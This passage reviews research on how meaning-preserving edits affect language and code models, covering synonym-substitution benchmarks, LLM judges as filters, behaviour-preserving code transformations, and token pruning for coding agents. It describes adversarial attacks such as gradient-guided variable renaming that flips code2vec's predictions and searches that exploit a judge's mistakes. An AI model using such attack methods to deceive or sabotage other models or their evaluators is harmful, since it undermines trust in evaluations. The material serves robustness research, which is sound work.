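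Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. They had Llama-3.3-70B replace words with synonyms and told it to preserve the meaning and leave technical terms alone. For comparison, they had it rearrange sentences without changing the wording, for example from active to passive.

| Benchmark | Average loss from synonyms | Average loss from rearranging |
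|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage (F1 score) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, clinical cases (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface wording than on abstract linguistic competence. That conclusion holds only if the synonyms preserved the meaning, and they report no human check of this. Their own example raises doubts. The question is which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The original options are names of theories, which the model was instructed not to change. A reader who knows Maslow's theory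 can probably still find the answer, so the edit may be label-preserving. But the question is also harder for people, because they now have to work out which theory each option refers to.

The size of the losses on MMLU would also fit damaged questions. Suppose that the rewriting made a share d of the questions so unclear that every model had to guess among the four options. A model with an original accuracy of a percent would then lose

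d × (a − 25) points.

With d at 17%, the formula predicts a loss of 9.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B, which started at 80.4% and lost 9.3. For two smaller models, Gemma-3-4b and Gemma-3-1b, it predicts losses of 5.5 and 2.3 points, and they lost 5.7 and 2.7. The fit is worse for GPT-5-Nano, which lost 10.2 points against a predicted 7.6. This rough fit doesn't prove that the questions were damaged, since models that overreact to unfamiliar wording could show the same pattern. But it suggests that larger models may have lost more on MMLU, one of the study's more surprising findings, simply because they had more correct answers to lose.

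On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less. The loss of 3.38 points on SQuAD is somewhat better evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the rewriting had to leave the answer unchanged and the passage gives a reader context for any odd word, though nobody checked those synonyms either.

Kostić and colleagues also warn that such edits make model rankings unreliable. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models before and after the edit and equals 1 if no pair changes places. For synonyms, the ranking was most stable on MMLU, the benchmark with the largest loss, where τ was 0.98. It was 0.93 on SQuAD and 0.89 on AMEGA. With 23 models there are 253 pairs, so about three changed places on MMLU and 14 on AMEGA.

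More careful rewording seems to do less harm, since the paraphrases in *Brittlebench* hardly changed most models' scores.

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade pupils' short answers to science questions and then altered the answers in several ways. Synonym substitution reduced the reliability of the grades more than any other edit, including typing errors. Paraphrasing had almost no effect or a slightly positive one. The difference also suggests that synonym substitution changed the meaning of some answers, because if the model were simply sensitive to new wording, paraphrasing should have made the grades less reliable too.

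Deng and colleagues took their synonyms from nlpaug, a software library that alters text automatically, and they print two of the altered answers. A pupil had correctly answered a question about what happens when someone closes a switch in a circuit with "The motor will go on". Substitution changed this to "The alarm will go off", which the model rightly marked wrong. The second answer became so garbled that it contained the phrase "none others them same materials". The model rejected it and wrongly stated that the pupil had named quartz. Deng and colleagues suggest that changes in meaning and grammar may explain the overall drop, but they don't report how many substitutions had such faults.

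### Language models as filters

A language model might be a better filter than cosine similarity, since the grading model in the motor example distinguished an alarm from a motor. Unlike a comparison of word embeddings, a language model uses the whole sentence, so it can in principle identify which sense of "recommend" a review uses.

Tran (2026) uses a language model in this way to check whether edits made by *perturber*, a tool from IBM Research, preserve meaning. The tool offers 68 kinds of edit that researchers can apply one at a time. Its synonym edit chooses WordNet synonyms that match the word's sense in context, as Chiang and Lee recommended. Llama-3.3-70B compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts, and judged that all the formatting edits preserved meaning but only 74% of the word-level edits did.

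The 74% figure is weak evidence about synonyms because it combines 15 kinds of edit, including typing errors, merged words and the removal of stop words, and Tran gives no separate figure for synonyms. All the pairs come from six short test inputs. Tran describes the results as a demonstration that the mechanism works, not as validated scores for each edit.

The judge responds to meaning to some extent. For edits meant to change the content, such as inserting hidden instructions, it gave a same-meaning verdict in 15% of cases on average, compared with 67% for edits meant to preserve it. But it also makes surprising mistakes, such as accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France" and so asks for a reason instead of the name of a city.

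Suppose an attack like PWWS used such a judge to filter its swaps, and the judge accepted 90% of valid swaps and, as with Tran's content-changing edits, 15% of invalid ones. If 200 of 1,000 swaps were valid, it would accept 180 of them and 120 of the 800 invalid ones, raising the valid share from 20% to 60%. This would be a big improvement over filters that hardly distinguish word senses, but 40% of the remaining swaps would still be invalid. The attack would then keep only the swaps that change the model's answer, which again favours invalid ones.

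A search can also exploit the judge's mistakes. TFAdjusted's swaps contained many wrong verb forms because LanguageTool failed to catch them. An attack that tries thousands of candidates against a language model will likewise find the ones that it wrongly accepts. Running a large model on every candidate would also be slow and expensive, so it is more practical to use the judge last, after faster and cheaper filters have removed most of the bad substitutes.

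The judge may also share the faults of the model whose work it checks. Kostić and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B to write their synonyms, and Tran used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. A model that substitutes "ladder of necessities" for "hierarchy of needs" when writing may well accept the same substitution when judging. A judge from a different developer would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

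None of the three studies from 2026 compares a judge's verdicts on synonym swaps with human verdicts. It would take fairly little work to give the judge opposites, synonyms for the wrong sense of the word and valid synonyms, and count how many of each it accepts. For the altered texts that pass, the best check on whether the correct answer has stayed the same is still to have people label a sample without having seen the originals.

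## Changing code without changing what it does

A programming language has a specification that sets out what each instruction does, so researchers can define exactly what an edit to code must preserve, and a computer can do much of the checking. Two readers can disagree about whether an edited English sentence still means the same thing, and no rule of English determines which of them is right.

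### When two programs are equivalent

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, call an edit semantics-preserving if the new program behaves like the old one on every possible input. It must return the same value or raise the same exception (the signal that something has gone wrong), and it must have the same outside effects, such as printing text or writing to a file. If one version stops, the other must stop too. Write ⟦P⟧(x) for everything an observer could record when program P runs on input x. Then P and P′ are equivalent if

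⟦P′⟧(x) = ⟦P⟧(x) for every input x.

An edit that meets this condition is behaviour-preserving.

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. If one could, it could also be used to decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. To test a program Q, it would compare a program that runs Q, discards any output and then returns 1 with a program that returns 1 immediately. These two programs are equivalent exactly when Q eventually stops.

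Turing's result rules out a universal checker, but particular edits can still be proved to preserve a program's behavior. Someone testing a model can choose which edits to use, so a handful of provably safe ones is enough. According to *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), the most common choices are renaming identifiers (names the programmer chose), inserting statements that never run, replacing statements with equivalent ones, and reordering unrelated statements.

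### Four edits to one function

This Python function adds up a list of prices and charges twice a fee:

```python
def bill(prices, fee):
    total = 0
    extra = 2 * fee
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total + extra
```

For the prices 5 and 7 and a fee of 1, it returns 14. The next version renames `total` to `goods`, adds an unused variable, changes the spacing and swaps the first two lines:

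```python
def bill(prices, fee):
    extra = 2*fee
    goods = 0
    spare = 0

    for price in prices:
        goods = goods + price
    return goods + extra
```

It still returns 14, and it matches the original on every other input as well. Each edit is safe only under certain conditions.

| Edit | Condition | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | Every use changes, the new name is free, and no code looks the name up as text | If the last line were `return eval("total + extra")`, Python would look for `total` at run time and report an error |
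| Add an unused statement | It has no outside effect, cannot fail, and no other code can detect it | A function that counts its own variables with `locals()` would return a different number |
| Reformat | Every line stays in the same block | Indenting the last line by one more level puts it inside the loop, and the function returns 7 |
| Reorder two lines | Neither line changes anything that the other reads or changes | Two lines that each read the next line of a file would receive each other's data |

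Renaming a variable to a name already in use can also change what the code does without producing an error message. If `total` is renamed to `price`, the loop overwrites the running total and the function returns 16.

The condition for reordering can be written with sets. Let R(A) be what line A reads and W(A) what it changes. Two neighbouring lines A and B can trade places if

W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) = ∅ and R(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅,

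where ∅ is the empty set. In `bill`, the first line changes only `total`, while the second reads `fee` and changes `extra`, so there is no overlap. For lines that print, read files or may raise exceptions, the sets have to include those effects too.

Reformatting is safer in Java or C, where braces mark the blocks and extra spaces between tokens rarely matter.

### Why a variable is safer to rename than a person

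Renaming a local variable avoids the problems that nicknames, pronouns and facts about a person can cause when a person's name is swapped in text. A local variable such as `total` exists only inside its function, which is its scope, and the language's rules determine which occurrences of the name refer to it. Code has no pronouns to adjust, and the computer uses the name only to tell the variable from others, so no outside fact about "total" can change the result.

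This protection does not apply when other code can use the name. If another part of the program calls the function with `bill(prices=[5, 7], fee=1)`, renaming the parameter `fee` would break that call. A method's body also does not always show which variables are local. *STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021) renamed variables in Python methods without access to the surrounding program, so it treated every variable as local, and some of its edits may have changed behaviour.

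Mahmud and colleagues are much more cautious. Their program leaves alone parameters, loop variables and any variable that a function assigns more than once, so it would not rename `total`, although doing so is safe. It takes new names from WordNet where it can and otherwise uses five random letters. A synonym of the wrong sense would ruin a sentence, but it doesn't change how code runs, so a variable called `clear` can safely become `acquit`.

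### Checking edits on whole projects

Proving that an edit preserves what code does depends on conditions that are hard to establish in large projects. Swapping the two sides of an addition is harmless for numbers but can change the result for strings, since "ab" + "cd" gives "abcd" and "cd" + "ab" gives "cdab". Python code usually doesn't state a variable's type, so Mahmud and colleagues infer the types first and skip any addition whose types they can't infer. They also avoid adding methods to classes that inspect their own contents, since even a method that never runs could change what such a class does.

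Mahmud and colleagues then tested each of their 14 edits separately on three open-source projects, applying it everywhere it fitted and running the project's own tests. For every edit, all 42,971 tests gave the same result as before. They note that this is not proof, because tests cover only some inputs. It is still far stronger evidence than a similarity score between two sentences, because a program that behaves differently on a tested input fails the test, however similar its code looks.

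### Attacks on models that name methods

Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec, a network that predicts a Java method's name from its body. For a method that sorts an array, code2vec correctly predicted "sort" with 98.54% confidence. After the attack renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence. When the attack instead added one unused variable, `upperhexdigits`, to the original method, the prediction changed to "escape", with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

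The attack finds such names with the same kind of gradient that *HotFlip* uses to rank character swaps. It calculates which name in the model's vocabulary should raise the model's error most and renames one variable everywhere it occurs. It then runs the model and repeats the process if the answer has not changed. It also checks that no other variable has the new name. It needs no synonym list or similarity filter, because almost any unused name preserves the program's behaviour.

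Code2vec kept its correct answer for only 6% of methods under the renaming attack and for about 22% when the attack added an unused variable. When the new names were drawn at random, with the same number of attempts, it stayed correct on only 34%. Two other networks, which had to choose the variable that belonged in a gap in a C# program, kept the right answer in 58% and 84% of cases when the attack renamed a different variable. They had at most about five choices, while code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, so the figures don't show which design is more robust.

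The table shows the defences that Yefet and colleagues tried on code2vec. The F1 score is 100 without a defence because they tested only methods that the original model had named correctly.

| Defence | F1 score without attack | Withstood renaming (%) | Withstood an unused variable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 | about 22 |
| Hide the most unusual variable name | 97.9 | 74.4 | 96.7 |
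| Train on altered programs as well | 95.0 | 68.8 | 99.3 |
| Hide all variable names, no retraining | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hide all variable names and retrain | 90.4 | 100 | 100 |

The second defence compares the embedding of each variable name with the average embedding of the other names and values in the method, and hides the most distant name if its distance exceeds a threshold. It takes little computation and works well here, but Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knew could restrict the search to names that fit the method better.

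Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) allowed a wider range of edits in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. Their attacker applies up to k edits in sequence from a fixed list, choosing the places and the new names to do the most damage. They also trained models on the most harmful versions that the attacker's search could find. They report significant gains in robustness across different programming languages and network designs.

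Springer and colleagues report that their edits also lowered the F1 score of code2seq, another network that predicts method names. The score fell from 0.414 to 0.389 when they renamed variables, to 0.336 when they wrapped code in an error handler, and to 0.312 when they added a print statement. Adding a print statement changes the program's output, so it doesn't preserve behaviour under the definition above. But it does preserve the label, because the method's correct name stays the same, so the test is still fair. The same edit would be invalid if the task were to predict what the program prints.

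### Whether CodeAttack preserves behaviour

Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, adapted the method of synonym attacks to code. Their program hides each token to see how strongly the model's output depends on it. It then has CodeBERT, a masked language model trained on code, suggest replacements for the most influential tokens. Three filters apply:

- An identifier must replace an identifier, a keyword a keyword, and a value a value.
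- The number of operators, which here include symbols such as `+` and brackets, may differ by at most one.
- The altered code must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original.

None of these filters checks what the code does. In `bill`, changing `total + price` to `total - price` keeps the number of operators the same and hardly affects the similarity, but the function then returns −10 instead of 14. The program also replaces individual occurrences of a token, so it may change one `total` and leave the others. The new name may then be undefined or refer to a different variable.

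Many of the altered programs could not run. Three annotators checked a sample of 60 and judged 70% of the C# code, 60% of the Java code and 76% of the Python code to be syntactically correct. Jha and Reddy did not measure the share that also kept its behaviour, but it cannot be higher. *COSET* (2019), a benchmark for models of code, distinguishes edits that preserve, approximate or change a program's behaviour. CodeAttack's filters allow all three kinds.

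Jha and Reddy claim less than equivalence for their edits. They target what they call the natural channel of code, the names, comments and layout that inform a human reader, with edits meant to look like small typing errors. Annotators rated the altered code 4.14 out of 5 for understandability, but only 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 for consistency with the original. Jha and Reddy also concede that a model could avoid the attack by compiling or running the code first, though compiling would not protect it against a properly renamed variable.

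The weak filters matter most when the task is translation. Across three models, the attack succeeded on 89% to 98% of programs translated from C# to Java. An attack counted as successful if it made the output match the reference translation of the original program less well. If the attack changes `+` to `-` in the C# code, a correct Java translation also contains `-` and scores lower. The success rates therefore include both the models' mistakes and correct translations of changed programs, in unknown proportions. Michel and colleagues describe the same fault in attacks on translation between human languages.

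### Results on recent models

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested whether models can predict what a short Python function returns for a given input. They replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones from popular projects. In a separate test, they rewrote the syntax, for example by turning `for` loops into `while` loops. They ran each altered function on the given input to confirm that the output was the same. One run doesn't prove that two functions are equivalent, but it is enough here because the model is asked only about that input.

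| Model | Original (%) | Variables renamed (%) | Syntax rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24 | 75.75 | 76.40 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20 | 93.88 | 87.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24 | 98.37 | 95.79 |

Renaming did not reduce Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell sharply, which Spiess and colleagues take as a sign of brittleness, but another of their results casts doubt on this. When they added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy on unaltered functions with their original inputs fell from 99.12% to 76.17%, almost the same as its score on renamed code. Wrongly predicted exceptions explained only a small part of that fall. The high original score may therefore depend on something particular to the first run, such as how much the model reasoned under the default settings, and renaming may have had little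 effect on accuracy.

Mahmud and colleagues tested coding agents, which search through a whole project and repair a reported fault over many steps. They gave 54 tasks to four models, Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, and ran each model in two software frameworks. Each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 altered versions. The repetition matters because an agent may fail a task it solved earlier, even if nothing has changed.

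The agents solved fewer tasks after the edits in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark. The loss was statistically significant in six of them, compared with about one expected by chance alone. The largest loss was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Robustness also depended on the framework. On the same benchmark, Qwen lost 0.2 points in one framework and 5.5 in the other.

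These losses are much smaller than code2vec's, but Mahmud and colleagues chose their edits at random, and searching for harmful edits would probably cause larger losses. However, two of the 14 edits add unused code containing words from the fault report. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for such a word and was distracted by the added lines. A human programmer running the same search would also have found those lines, so not all of the loss comes from reading code superficially.

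### Is code harder to change than text?

Several researchers say code is harder to change than text. Springer and colleagues write that code poses an additional challenge compared with images and natural language, because an edit must preserve what the code does. Yefet and colleagues add that methods designed for text ignore the repeated occurrences of a variable and may produce code that doesn't compile.

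The standard is stricter for code than for prose. A film review still makes sense if "pranks" replaces "jokes", but one wrong token can stop a program from running. Applying TextFooler to code mostly breaks it. In Jha and Reddy's tests, it replaced the keyword `public` with "audiences" and `void` with "cancelling".

A strict standard is easier to work with when a computer can check it, though. A local variable has a practically unlimited number of valid new names, whereas few words have many synonyms that fit a given sentence, so an attacker on code can concentrate on finding a name that changes the model's answer. For the edits that attacks on code mostly use, preserving behaviour is therefore easier than preserving the meaning of a sentence.

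The claim is more convincing for free rewriting. Replacing one sorting algorithm with another is like paraphrasing a sentence, and no general method can confirm that such a rewrite is equivalent. Tests can still expose many errors in the new code, whereas there is no agreed definition of equivalent meaning to test a paraphrase against. Using only safe edits makes the test of a model narrower, since a model that withstands renaming may still fail on a different algorithm.

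### When the names carry the answer

A behaviour-preserving edit is label-preserving only if the correct answer depends on behaviour alone. That holds for predicting a function's output. It doesn't hold for finding unused variables, because adding one changes the answer, and it often fails for summarising code. Consider two functions:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height

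def cost(price, quantity):
    return price * quantity
```

One function might multiply two numbers to get the area of a rectangle, and another to get the cost of a purchase. If a program renames everything in them to `f`, `a` and `b`, the two functions become identical, and nobody could tell from the code which summary should mention a rectangle and which a purchase. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) cites an argument from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) that adversarial examples should preserve natural semantics as well as operational semantics. The code should run as before and also still make sense to a human reader, which a compiler cannot judge.

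Misleading names can also cause errors that a careful reader would avoid. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a function called `max` that returns the larger of two numbers and renamed it `sum`. The model CodeT5 then summarised it as "Sum of two terms", although the code still compared the numbers. Across six programming languages, replacing function names with random words lowered the average BLEU score of CodeT5's summaries from 19.55 to 14.84. BLEU measures word overlap with a summary written by a person, so part of the drop may come from losing information that only the original name contained.

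The average probably understates the effect, because the edit may not have worked on the Java functions. Java scores hardly changed for any of the four models, and one model's score was identical to two decimal places. In the other five languages, CodeT5 lost about 3 to 11 points.

The same renaming had almost no effect on clone detection, in which a model decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. CodeT5's F1 score was 95.00 before the renaming and 95.10 after. The correct answer depends on what the code does, which renaming a function doesn't change.

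## Why code tokens can often be removed

Deleting tokens from a program usually breaks it, unlike renaming a function. A Java program with one closing bracket missing, for example, won't compile. But a model may summarise the program, or find it in a large collection, nearly as well when half of the program's tokens have been removed. When papers report that removing code tokens has little effect, this refers to a model's score on tasks like these.

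Deleting tokens from a program can change its behaviour without changing its label. The correct summary is still that of the original program, and the model has to produce it from the remaining tokens. As with stop words, this works only if programs reduced to the same tokens also have the same correct answer.

### Stripping a function step by step

This Java method counts the people aged 18 or over in a list of ages:

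```java
public int countAdults(int[] ages) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int age : ages) {
        if (age >= 18) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

It has 39 tokens if each name, keyword, number and symbol counts as one. The table removes them in stages.

| Removed so far | What remains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | `public int countAdults int ages int count 0 for int age ages if age 18 count return count` | 18 |
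| Keywords and types as well | `countAdults ages count 0 age ages age 18 count count` | 10 |
| Everything but the method's name | `countAdults` | 1 |

None of these versions would compile, but a reader could summarise any of them as "counts the adults".

One reason is that Java's grammar makes most of the symbols predictable. Of the 21 symbols, 18 are brackets and separators, and a programmer could put nearly all of them back, since a parameter list needs brackets and every open block has to close. Some keywords are also easy to guess. For example, the method returns `count`, which starts at 0, so its type is probably `int`. The other three symbols, the operators `=`, `>=` and `++`, are less predictable. For example, the remaining tokens don't show whether the condition was `age >= 18` or `age > 18`.

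The other reason is that names indicate much of what the code is about. If the names were single letters, a reader could tell only that the method counts the numbers that are at least 18.

### Which tokens matter to a model

In *Natural Is the Best*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much each kind of token contributes to code search and summarisation. In code search, a model ranks methods by how well they match a description. A query scores 1 if the right method comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and the average over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank. In summarisation, a model describes a method in a sentence, and a BLEU score measures how closely its wording matches the programmer's own description.

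The researchers removed one kind of token at a time from a large collection of Java methods and retrained CodeBERT and CodeT5 on what was left. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model lost. The kinds overlap, so the shares don't add up to 100.

| Removed | Share of tokens (search) | Search, CodeBERT | Search, CodeT5 | Summary, CodeBERT | Summary, CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
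| Symbols | 51.38 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Identifiers | 15.48 | 12.52 | 8.81 | 3.83 | 4.88 |
| Control structures | 11.90 | 3.77 | 2.54 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Method calls | 37.47 | 8.21 | 6.81 | 2.21 | 0.88 |
| Method signature | 15.96 | 12.65 | 9.21 | 14.64 | 18.94 |
| Random half of all tokens | 50 | 17.77 | 14.42 | 18.95 | 15.53 |

Removing a random tenth of the tokens lowered CodeBERT's search score by 4.98%, and removing all the symbols lowered it by less. A computer needs the symbols to run a program, but the names matter far more for these two tasks.

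When Wang and colleagues removed "identifiers", they removed only names used in expressions, which are mostly variables. In `countAdults`, that would be four of the 39 tokens. The method's name is part of the signature, which explains why removing the signature damages summaries much more. A programmer who calls a method `countAdults` is likely to describe it as counting adults.

The summarisation test requires little of the code's logic. Removing all control keywords, such as `if` and `for`, along with their conditions lowered CodeBERT's BLEU score only from 18.58 to 18.57. In the example, this would delete `if (age >= 18)`, so the remaining code would no longer show which ages count. A model can still write "counts the adults" by relying on the name.

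Retraining also helps, because it lets a model learn to do without the missing tokens. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4, without retraining it, on 400 pairs of a method and a description, half of them mismatched. GPT-4 judged 85% of the pairs correctly with the original code, 78% without symbols and 66% without identifiers. Guessing would give 50%, so removing the symbols eliminated a fifth of GPT-4's advantage over guessing, and removing the identifiers eliminated more than half.

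### Choosing tokens by attention

These experiments have a practical purpose, because shorter inputs are cheaper to process. Wang and colleagues give the main computation in CodeBERT as

4LC² + 2L²C,

where L is the number of tokens and C = 768 is the length of each token's embedding. For an average method of about 113 tokens, the first term is nearly 14 times the second, so the cost grows almost in proportion to length. Halving the length should save about 52%, and the measured saving in training time for code search was 51.5%. For summarisation it was only 32%, since the part of the model that writes the summary takes time as well.

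An earlier method, DietCode, uses attention weights to choose which parts of the code to keep. These weights determine how much each token contributes when a transformer updates its representation of another token. In *Diet Code Is Healthy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) averaged the attention that tokens received across all of CodeBERT's layers. Among Java keywords, `private` and `public` received much more attention than `if` and `switch`. Among statements, method signatures received the most.

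DietCode gives each statement S a score a(S), a weighted average of its tokens' attention. It then keeps the statements with the highest total score that fit into a limit of L tokens:

maximise k₁a(S₁) + … + kₙa(Sₙ), subject to k₁|S₁| + … + kₙ|Sₙ| ≤ L,

where |S| is the number of tokens in a statement, and k is 1 if DietCode keeps the statement and 0 if it doesn't. This is the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items that a bag can hold. Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to those of the unpruned model with about 40% less computation.

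Attention is a poor guide to which tokens can be removed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, closing brackets and semicolons received a lot of attention, yet models hardly need them. Attention also varies between models. When Wang and colleagues ranked the 1,000 tokens with the most attention in CodeBERT and in CodeT5, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43.

Their own method, SlimCode, deletes tokens by kind rather than by attention. It removes symbols early and names in the signature last. The table compares CodeBERT's scores after each method removes about half of the tokens.

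| Method | Search | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0.743 | 18.58 |
| All symbols removed | 0.722 | 18.47 |
| SlimCode | 0.719 | 18.63 |
| DietCode | 0.651 | 17.67 |
| Random tokens removed | 0.611 | 15.06 |

SlimCode does no better on code search than deleting every symbol, so symbol deletion probably accounts for most of its success. DietCode beats random deletion only slightly, although this comparison comes from the team behind SlimCode, a competing method.

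The results for GPT-4 are less convincing. Its accuracy on the 400 pairs was 74% after SlimCode removed 40% of the tokens, but 87% after it removed 50%, which is higher than on the original code. Removing another 10% of the tokens is unlikely to raise accuracy by 13 points. The claim that SlimCode makes GPT-4 cheaper to use and slightly more precise depends on the 50% result alone.

### Reducing a program until the answer changes

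DietCode and SlimCode fix the amount to delete and then measure the loss. One can also delete as much as possible while the model's answer stays the same, as input reduction does with text. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, did this with delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a fault:

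1. Split the program into two parts and check whether the model gives the same answer for either part alone.
2. If not, check the program with each part left out in turn.
3. If a shorter version keeps the answer, continue from there. Otherwise, split the program into smaller parts.
4. Stop when removing any single token would change the answer.

In one example, code2vec had to predict the name of an Android method from its body, and correctly answered `onCreate`. An Android developer could infer this from `super.onCreate(savedInstanceState)`, which calls the parent class's version of the method, or from `setContentView`, which sets up the screen. The researchers let the procedure delete single characters, and it reduced the method to

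```java
d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}
```

The model had to predict the first `onCreate`. The only clue left was the second `onCreate`, and the model still predicted the name correctly with a confidence of 0.79. The Android code and the word `super` were evidently unnecessary for this prediction.

On average, the procedure removed 62% of the tokens it was allowed to remove for code2vec and 61% for code2seq. It could remove only some tokens because these models accept only code that follows Java's grammar. Of the roughly 350 shortened versions it generated per method, only about 37 followed that grammar. Two other models were used to find where a Python function used the wrong variable. For these models, the procedure had to keep every variable but could break the grammar, and it removed 94% and 89% of the other tokens.

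Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a few simple patterns and take little account of the function as a whole. But the result for misused variables isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose a function called `area` takes `width` and `height` and returns `width * width`. The variables alone, `width height width width`, give reason to suspect that the last one is wrong, and a human reviewer might notice the error in the same way.

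Even if a fragment is enough to produce an answer, the model may not have relied on it when it had the whole program, and a search through hundreds of versions tends to find fragments that the model responds to oddly. Averaged over all the models, the procedure could remove 64.8% of the tokens without changing a wrong answer and 62.9% without changing a correct one, so an answer that survives heavy deletion is no more likely to be right.

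### Broken syntax and coding agents

Coding agents have made the cost of long inputs more pressing. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 76% of its tokens to read files and directories.

Symbols in code are easy to delete because they are predictable, and general methods for shortening prompts work badly on code for the same reason. Selective Context, for example, uses a language model to estimate the probability p of each token from the text before it, then removes the tokens with the least information, −log₂ p. If a closing bracket has a probability of 0.99 and an operator has a probability of 0.3, the bracket carries about 0.01 bits and the operator about 1.7. The method will delete the bracket first, although the program can't run without it.

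Wang and colleagues measured how often shortened Python code still followed the language's grammar.

| Method | Valid code (%) |
|---|---|
| No shortening | 98.5 |
| LLMLingua-2 (removes tokens) | 0.29 |
| Selective Context (removes tokens) | 12.4 |
| Random tokens removed | 49.6 |
| Relevant functions retrieved whole | 92.3 |
| Relevant functions, then random lines removed | 78.2 |
| Relevant functions, then SWE-Pruner | 87.3 |

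SWE-Pruner removes whole lines. When the agent issues a command to read a file, it also writes a question, such as "How is authentication handled?", and a small model scores each token for relevance to that question. The program keeps lines whose average score is above 0.5. It beats random line removal by only nine points, so much of its advantage over the token-based methods comes from removing whole lines and starting from complete functions. A function can remain grammatical after losing a line, but it may behave differently.

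Broken grammar matters more for some tasks than for others. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, with a target of cutting the code to a quarter of its length for each method.

| Code supplied | Completions that match exactly (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 40.5 | 54.05 |
| None | 13.5 | 38.39 |
| After Selective Context | 22.0 | 55.36 |
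| After LLMLingua-2 | 15.5 | 55.36 |
| After SWE-Pruner | 31.5 | 59.46 |

LLMLingua-2 left the code almost useless for completing a program but did not hurt answers to questions about one. The percentages for questions imply a test of only about 110 items, so small differences mean little. But with a second model, LLMLingua-2 lowered the share of correct answers from 49.11% to 43.36%. Even SWE-Pruner lowered the completion score by nine points, presumably because the exact next line can depend on a detail that looked irrelevant.

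Agents coped better with shortened code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 353 without SWE-Pruner and 360 with it, using 23% fewer tokens. (Elsewhere the paper gives this reduction as 39%.) With GLM 4.6, the agent solved 277 without SWE-Pruner and 283 with it, using 38% fewer tokens. These gains are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. Although the agents read shortened text, they edited the real files and could ask for the missing lines at any time, a safeguard that a summarising model lacks.

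On a sample of 50 tasks, the agent solved 62% without shortening, 64% with SWE-Pruner and 54% with LLMLingua-2. Wang and colleagues think the broken syntax probably caused LLMLingua-2's lower score. But LongCodeZip, a method that left 89.3% of code valid in the grammar test, also scored 54%. With so few tasks, the eight-point gap between 62% and 54% is only four repairs.

A successor, *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the separate scoring model with a small classifier trained on the internal representations that the agent's own model forms as it reads. The agent reads each output in full once, and only the lines the classifier keeps remain in its context for later steps. On questions about code, this reduced token use by up to 39% and changed average quality ratings by at most 0.24 on a ten-point scale.

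Results on repair tasks were mixed. With MiMo-V2-Flash, the agent solved 345 of the 500 tasks instead of 326 but used 7.4% more input tokens. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it solved 335 instead of 341 but used 13.5% fewer input tokens. It made more calls to the model in both cases, so shortening each output doesn't guarantee that a run will use fewer tokens overall. The original SWE-Pruner solved only 320 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a less favourable result than any in the first paper.

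### Shortening code without losing anything

Token Sugar avoids the problem by replacing code instead of deleting it. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sugar*, collected 799 common patterns from Python solutions to programming exercises and gave each a shorthand. One pattern covers loops such as

```python
for i in range(n): items.append(i)
```

The shorthand keeps `i`, adds a single new token that stands for the whole pattern, and then lists `n; items; i`. A program can expand this into the original line. If T is the replacement and c the code, then

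T⁻¹(T(c)) = c.

Two different programs never have the same shorthand, so the method is safe for any task, including running the code after expansion.

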